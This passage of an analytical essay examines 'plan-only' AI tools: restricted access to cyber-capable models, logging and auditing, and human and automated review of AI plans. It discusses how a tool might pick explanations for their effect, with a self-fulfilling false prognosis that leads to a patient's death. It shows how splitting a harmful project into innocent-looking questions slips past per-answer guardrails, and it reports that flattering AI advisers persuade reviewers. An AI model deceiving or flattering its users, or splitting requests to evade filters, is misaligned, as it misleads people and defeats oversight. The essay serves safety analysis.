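A lead of a few months can still help defenders. If vetted companies get a tool in January and an equally good open model appears in June, defenders have five months to repair flaws. A software maker that needs three months finishes in time, but a hospital that needs eight months is exposed for three. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so better search tools won't necessarily help defenders finish sooner.

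An open model lets a lone attacker avoid all customer checks, and nobody can recall it once it is released, but it also helps rival states and companies catch up. Four months of exclusive access to a design tool usually won't give a state much of a lead if the weapon takes two years to field.

Theft can spread a model more selectively. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could protect their models from the most capable states, because complete security would take years and drive away many of the companies' foreign researchers. They recommend security good enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so only two governments would then have the tool.

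Outsiders can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI has seen more groups attempt it. A plan-only tool would also be exposed, because outsiders could train a model on its plans. Limiting the number of questions users can ask would slow distillation, but also legitimate research.

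### Power for those with access

Restricting access keeps out some attackers, but it gives those who have access an advantage over those who don't. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By June just over 200 had it, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

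Size and reputation seem to help applicants get access. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists Accenture, IBM, PwC, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among OpenAI's cybersecurity partners. Some security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The restriction here may protect large companies but leave small ones worse off than attackers.

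The developer has the greatest advantage because it doesn't have to apply for access. Before any customer had access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The Vanguard USA relays a report that OpenAI told the software's owners about all of the flaws it found. But its customer checks didn't require this, and a less scrupulous company could have kept the flaws secret.

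A government can also take control of access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was about a way around Fable's safeguards and considered the problem minor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

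The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. This short episode suggests how a government could turn a safety restriction into a national advantage. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law setting out a fair and transparent process.

### Constraints on those with access

Several measures could limit what the people inside do with a tool. The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume competent enforcement.

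| Measure | Lone attacker | Company using the tool | State | Insider at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Strong | Weak | Weak | None |
| Logs of internal use | None | None, unless it owns the tool | Weak | Strong, if he can't edit them |
| Approval by several parties | Weak | Moderate | Depends on who appoints them | Strong, if they are independent |
| Outside auditors | Weak | Strong, with legal powers | Weak, unless international | Strong, with access to the logs |
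| Wider access for defenders | Mixed: he may get in too | Strong against a monopoly | Moderate | Moderate |

Logs suit a plan-only tool particularly well because the tool only produces answers, so a complete log contains everything it did. Suppose an executive asks 200 questions while preparing to seize power, and an auditor reads a random 1% of everyone's questions. She has about an 87% chance of reading at least one of his (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). However, a single question about how army officers choose sides might look like ordinary political research. She would do better to read every question from the few people who can use the tool without guardrails.

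For those people, a company could also require three others to approve each use. If each approver had a 10% chance of going along with an abuse, and they decided independently, all three would do so one time in a thousand. But if the chief executive appointed all three, they might well decide alike, and the chance could be close to 10%. Anthropic already reviews applications to its Specialized Access tier with the US government. This makes it harder for Anthropic to favour a friend, but it doesn't protect other countries from something that Anthropic and the government both want.

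Outside auditors could constrain a company if the law let them see its logs and question its staff. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best host for projects like Glasswing. Auditors who depend on a government can do little to constrain it. This is why chemical-weapons inspectors work for an international organisation, and the kind of treaty Bengio suggested could create a similar one for AI. AI inspectors would have a harder job, though, because a government can hide a copy of a model far more easily than a chemical plant.

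Wider access gives the same tool to people who might otherwise fall behind, so it doesn't require anyone to supervise the powerful. In August, OpenAI made a similar argument for expanding Daybreak, saying that defenders everywhere needed its models before attackers could use AI on a large scale. But each new member adds a chance of a leak. If each of 200 organisations has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%. With 200,000 members and the same odds, there would be about 200 leaks a year. A developer admitting that many would have to give most of them a more limited version and keep monitoring for misuse.

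Wider access to the tool helps more when it finds software flaws, which defenders can repair, than when it designs new weapons. Giving more governments a weapon design would make their power more equal by arming all of them.

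## Reviewing plans and answers before they are used

People can check each plan from a plan-only tool before anyone acts on it, regardless of who has access to the tool. The tool seems ideal for such review because nothing happens until somebody reads its output and decides what to do.

A reviewer's job is easier when the user wants the review to succeed. If our engineer's propeller has a flaw that would make it break apart in flight, the engineer will gladly help a reviewer find it. But her employer might want the propeller for drones that will attack a neighbouring country. The design may then have no flaws, and the employer has a strong reason to make the project look harmless.

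### Explaining a plan

In his exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote out his planning tool in pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. Suppose a city wants its ambulances to arrive sooner. The program would work like this:

1. Turn the request into a score, such as the average wait for an ambulance.
2. Take a possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best one so far.
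4. Repeat this for every other possible action.
5. Report the best action.

Karnofsky pictured the report as something like the display in Google Maps. It would break the action into parts and show what would happen at different times and under different assumptions. The city's officials could study the report before moving any ambulances.

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that these few lines hid most of the difficulty. No program can go through every possible action, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to search selectively, so the plan it reports depends on which plans its search finds easily as well as on the score the user asked for.

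He also thought that people might be unable to verify why a plan works. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A medical planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm just by thinking about it that the protein would fold correctly. A reviewer could now check the folding with a separate program, but she couldn't follow that program's reasoning either, and she would still need years of trials to find out whether the protein cured anyone.

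Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans people can understand creates new ways to fail, because the tool then has to choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. He illustrated this with an example from a reader, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool answers that he can't, that he will die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and the forecast was accurate because the patient acted on it.

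The tool's explanations can fail in different ways, depending on how they are scored. If the tool favours explanations that lead to good outcomes, it may tell the patient something false whenever that would work better. If it favours explanations that make him happy, it may persuade him to take drugs.

Bur's example is a strong objection to any tool that searches for explanations with useful effects. It is weaker against Karnofsky's sketch, in which the program searches only for actions and then describes the best one. Bengio and colleagues also try to prevent this kind of failure by banning rewards to a Predictor for the effects of its answers. But a plan for a whole city may have thousands of consequences, and somebody still has to decide which of them the officials see. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't made much progress on specifying precisely how much safety a person adds by approving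 a machine's suggestion.

### Danger in the plan itself

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in 2023 that a powerful plan can be dangerous regardless of what produced it. He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a fast computer copy of a human brain. He thought carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody with hostile aims had written it.

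His reason is that selecting plans for success also selects for instrumental goals, such as gathering resources and removing possible threats, as it did with the plan for finishing a bridge on time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 out of a million plans seize large amounts of resources, and that one in 1,000 of these succeeds, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. Then 100 of the successful plans seize resources and nine don't. Plans that seize resources make up 10% of all plans but 92% of the successful ones.

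This selection effect seems real, but Bensinger's conclusion also requires that most of the successful plans be deadly. One reader said he didn't see why they would be, since the only condition is that the plan succeeds. A plan might get its resources by raising money and renting computers.

The other common objection is that real AI systems don't draw plans at random. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that training doesn't choose randomly among all the networks that fit the data, and that learning from human text gives a network somewhat human habits of thought. Another reader pointed out that people could ask a model how a human would pursue the goal, and get a very different set of plans. Bensinger had partly anticipated this objection, writing that a system can model people without resembling them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

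The objection is persuasive for tasks people already know how to do, because a model has many human plans to learn from. It is less persuasive for the superhuman tasks Bensinger had in mind, because no human plans exist for them. A user can also bring back the selection effect by asking for the plan most likely to succeed.

A reviewer should therefore look at what people would acquire while carrying out a plan, as well as at its result. People carry out a plan-only tool's plan over months or years, so they can stop when a step looks wrong, unlike the people in Bensinger's example, who can do nothing more after pressing a button. This only helps if they object to the step, and a government that wants to dominate its neighbours may welcome a plan that involves seizing resources.

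### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes a few seconds. Proofs in a formal language, such as the Lean versions of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, are also easier to check than to find, because a computer can check them. But the computer only checks that the proof fits the theorem as written, so a person still has to make sure that the theorem is the one people wanted.

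Code is also fairly easy to check if it comes with good tests, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. They are better at showing that a program does its job than at showing that it does nothing else. A program that sorted a company's files correctly and secretly copied them to a competitor would pass every test of its sorting.

New biology is harder to check because, as King notes, proof settles mathematical claims but science needs physical experiments. Designing another thousand phages would have taken the Stanford researchers far less work than making and testing them. Testing a phage on one strain of bacteria also reveals little about what it would do to all the others.

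Scientists have the advantage that, in King's words, "nature is honest". An experiment may be noisy or badly designed, but bacteria don't deliberately mislead researchers the way people in politics and war often mislead each other. A rival who learns of a plan can act to make it fail, and a general can't fight the same war 300 times to see how often the plan works. Judging a strategy may therefore take almost as much skill as devising one.

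King also warns that AI scientists could "automate error". If a tool relies on one wrong measurement of a metal's strength, the mistake may affect every propeller it designs, and a reviewer who uses the same data will approve the flawed designs.

### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical reduces over-reliance but may increase under-reliance, so reviewers need to be able to tell good advice from bad.

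People aren't very good at reviewing an AI's plans and answers. In the experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was correct in about two-thirds of these, so they would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

Changing how the AI presented its advice didn't solve the problem, because it made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%.

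Expertise seems to help reviewers only modestly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about tutoring. When people saw only an AI's label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Both groups made fewer such mistakes without AI suggestions.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance, which is sometimes what a reviewer should do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to advice that was usually wrong almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without a financial incentive, people with the advice answered more questions and felt more confident, but were correct only about a third as often as people without it. Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more.

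The most useful evidence for reviewers is about feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and gave a new answer. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

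When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to distrust the bad adviser, which persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the good one. Without this feedback, the bad adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time and the good one 38%, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate comparison, AI advisers were more persuasive than human ones (83% against 65%), and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

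These results are from short tasks, and Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found difficult and were unsure about. An engineer with two weeks to study a drawing in her own field should do better than a student with five minutes to discuss an unfamiliar physics problem. She also gets quick feedback, because she can put the propeller on a test stand. But a ministry that follows advice about a rival's intentions may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Reviewers of the most important plans may therefore be like the participants who got no feedback.

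One fairly easy improvement is for people to form their own view first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when a person and an AI system judge a case independently and somebody then combines the two judgements. Our engineer could write down the three most likely ways for a propeller to fail before she reads the tool's own safety analysis. This works less well when the plan is so new that she has no idea what to expect.

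### A guardrail that estimates harm

Better reviewers and more feedback will do little to stop someone who wants a plan to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues would therefore put a guardrail between the tool and its user. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI itself does the checking, in three steps:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates how likely the output is to violate at least one of them.
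3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system withholds the output.

Suppose the rule forbids helping anyone build weapons. A narrow interpretation covers only things that explode. A broader one covers any part meant for a military vehicle, and the broadest covers any part that would fit one. The broadest interpretation would block our engineer's propeller even if she only wanted to survey crops. The designers would have to decide how unlikely an interpretation must be before the guardrail can ignore it. The guardrail could also refer ambiguous cases to a person.

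The user may lie about what he wants the output for. The design by Bengio and colleagues separates claims from facts, so if he wrote that the propeller was for a crop-survey aircraft, the system wouldn't automatically treat that as true. But most people who say such things are telling the truth, so without other evidence against him, the system would probably give him the drawing.

The 2026 version compares what would probably happen if the system released an answer with what would happen if it withheld it. It uses odds, the probability that the harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. If H is the harmful event and α the threshold, the system withholds the answer when

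log odds of H if released − log odds of H if withheld ≥ α

Suppose the chance of a border war is 0.10% if the system withholds an answer and 0.15% if it releases it. Releasing the answer raises the odds by about half, so the natural log odds rise by about 0.41. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the user gets the answer.

Because the rule is based on how much an answer multiplies the odds, it treats some very different risks alike. An answer that raises the chance of war from 50% to 60% also multiplies the odds by 1.5, so it would pass too, although it adds 10 percentage points of risk instead of 0.05. This is a serious weakness during a crisis, when the chance of war is already high. A designer could add a second limit on the absolute increase.

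The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is usually true, but if a government sees signs of an attack and asks the AI whether its radar is faulty, withholding the answer could be more dangerous than giving it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Ten harmful questions in a million

Even a good filter will mostly flag harmless questions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose people ask a plan-only tool 1,000,000 questions, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 harmless questions and nine or ten harmful ones.

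| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 989,990 | about 989,991 |

Only one question in 100,000 is harmful. A flagged question is 95 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, which makes the filter useful, but only about one flagged question in 1,050 is harmful.

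If the system withheld every flagged answer, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless questions to stop nine or ten harmful ones. Human reviewers could release most of the harmless answers, but at ten minutes per flag, they would need almost 1,700 hours. If the million questions arrived in one day, reviewing the flags that day would take about 210 people working eight hours each.

Each reviewer would read 48 flags a day and see a true case about once every 22 working days. Releasing the answer would be the right decision for all the other flags, so she could easily start approving everything, like the army targeter who kept clicking "accept". She would also rarely get feedback, because most people who receive a dangerous answer don't report what they did with it.

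A second filter would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave about nine true cases and 100 false ones, so about one in 12 of the remaining cases would be true. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second instance of Scientist AI could check the first when the stakes are high. But an identical copy would repeat the first one's mistakes, so the second filter would need different training, or at least a different question to answer.

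The developer could also make the filter less sensitive. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless question in 10,000 but caught only 60% of the harmful ones, reviewers would have about 106 flags to read, including six true cases. One person could manage that, but four harmful answers would get through instead of one or none.

### Plans in harmless-looking pieces

These calculations assume that a harmful request arrives in one piece. But a user can split a project into questions that each seem innocent. An engineer planning a long-range attack drone might ask about efficient propellers, light batteries and navigation without satellites, all of which would also interest a company that surveys remote forests.

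Suppose he asks 20 such questions, and each looks so ordinary that the filter flags it only 1% of the time, the same rate as for harmless questions. The chance that it flags at least one is about 18%. Even then, a reviewer who saw only the flagged question would probably release the answer.

A filter that correctly estimates the harm of each answer can still let the whole plan through. Suppose an attack starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and each of the 20 answers multiplies the odds by 1.5, as in the border-war example. Each answer is below the threshold, but together they multiply the odds by about 3,300, which raises the chance of success to about 77%. Real answers wouldn't combine so neatly, and a good estimator might detect the pattern well before the twentieth question. But access to the earlier questions isn't enough if the guardrail measures only how much the next answer would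 add.

Bengio and colleagues mention a budget for total risk as one remedy but leave it to future work. If the budget allowed a project to triple the odds at most, the system would release two of these answers and withhold the third. To enforce this, it would have to identify which questions belong to the same project. A user could spread the questions over several accounts, though identity checks would make this harder, or over several companies' tools, where no single developer could see them all. An honest research group with many projects might also use up its budget by accident.

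People can also get the missing information elsewhere. If the tool refuses only the navigation question, the engineer still has his propeller and battery, and can hire someone who knows navigation. The refusal may even help him a little by showing him which part of the project is considered dangerous.

### Who reviews the plans

A good reviewer has to understand the plan, have a reason to object to harm, and have the power to stop it. The four most likely reviewers meet these requirements to different degrees.

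| Reviewer | What the reviewer knows | Reason to object | Reason to let harm through |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The purpose and local conditions | Strong if the plan would hurt the user | May want the harm |
| Developer | The tool, and all of a user's questions to it | Reputation and legal liability | Income from large customers, or ambitions of its own |
| Outside board | Whatever the others disclose | Professional judgement, if its members are independent | Dependence on whoever appoints or pays it |
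| Government | Secret intelligence, besides what the law lets it demand | Security of its own country | May want the same advantage as the user |

Users are the best reviewers for catching unintended flaws in a plan or answer, but the worst for catching harm that they or their employers intend. Our engineer knows far more about her firm's aircraft than anyone on an outside board, but her employer can tell her to ignore what happens to the propellers after they leave the factory.

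The developer can see every question a customer asks, so it is well placed to notice when someone requests a plan in pieces. It has good reason to refuse an anonymous customer who pays $20 a month, but it may find it much harder to refuse a ministry that pays $2 billion a year, particularly if the ministry also regulates the developer.

An outside board can be more independent, but its members have to learn about dangerous plans to judge them. Each additional member brings knowledge that might help the board catch a problem, but also increases the risk of a leak. A board that met monthly would be too slow for most questions. It might be more useful for reviewing the guardrail's rules and a sample of its decisions, along with the few projects that could affect the balance of power.

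### Dual-use research and secret patents

Governments already review some information before it spreads. Under a 1951 law, the US patent office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force. The office issues roughly 100 new ones in a typical year, out of several hundred thousand applications.

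The system shows that a government can search a huge number of technical documents for a few sensitive ones. But its reviewers have an easier task than those of a plan-only tool, because a patent application describes a complete invention and explains how it works, while a question to the tool may be one sentence from the middle of a project. Patent review also has a large gap, because a company can avoid it by keeping its process a trade secret. Someone with a stolen copy of the tool would similarly avoid any review of its plans and answers.

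Secrecy orders can also be mistaken. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for a device that encrypted messages. The National Security Agency, which had asked for the order, had its own interest in the matter because part of its work was reading other people's messages. The government withdrew the order within a few months, after Davida and his university protested.

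Reviewers of dual-use biology have relied more on outside scientists. In 2011, after two teams had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, a US advisory board recommended that journals leave out important details of the methods. A few months later, the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in 2012.

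The board had seen the papers only after the experiments were over, so it could advise on who should read about the work but not on whether to do it. The United States later required many research institutions to review certain experiments on listed organisms earlier. A list is easy to apply, but it can miss a dangerous project that nobody thought to include. The 12 to 6 vote suggests that even well-informed reviewers may disagree about how much harm information would do. Developers of a plan-only tool could likewise review a large project when it starts, as well as each answer the tool gives.

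### When the reviewer wants the same thing

A defence agency reviews patents to protect its own country's advantage. It can use a secrecy order to stop an inventor from telling others about a new radar, but the government can still use the invention. If the review works perfectly, rivals take longer to learn about the radar and the country's lead lasts longer, so from a neighbouring country's point of view the review has increased the strategic risk.

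The same thing could happen with a government's plan-only tool. Suppose a ministry asks for an air-defence network that would stop all of a neighbour's missiles. Honest, expert and thorough reviewers would check whether the network works, what it costs and whether it might shoot down an airliner. But they might never ask what happens when the neighbour can no longer deter an attack, or they might ask and regard the answer as the project's purpose.

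People have to specify which harmful event H the guardrail looks for, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative decision. If the ministry defines H as harm to its own citizens, even a perfectly accurate guardrail will miss harm to everyone else. Adding reviewers from the same ministry wouldn't change this. A company's reviewers could similarly overlook the harm in a plan to ruin its competitors.

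The neighbour has the strongest reason to object, but the ministry can't show the plan to the neighbour without revealing how the network works. Two governments might avoid this problem by agreeing on a definition of H and having a guardrail they had both inspected check their plans in private. Each government would learn only whether the other's plan had passed. They would still need a way to check that neither was keeping a second tool, without a guardrail, for plans it didn't want to submit.
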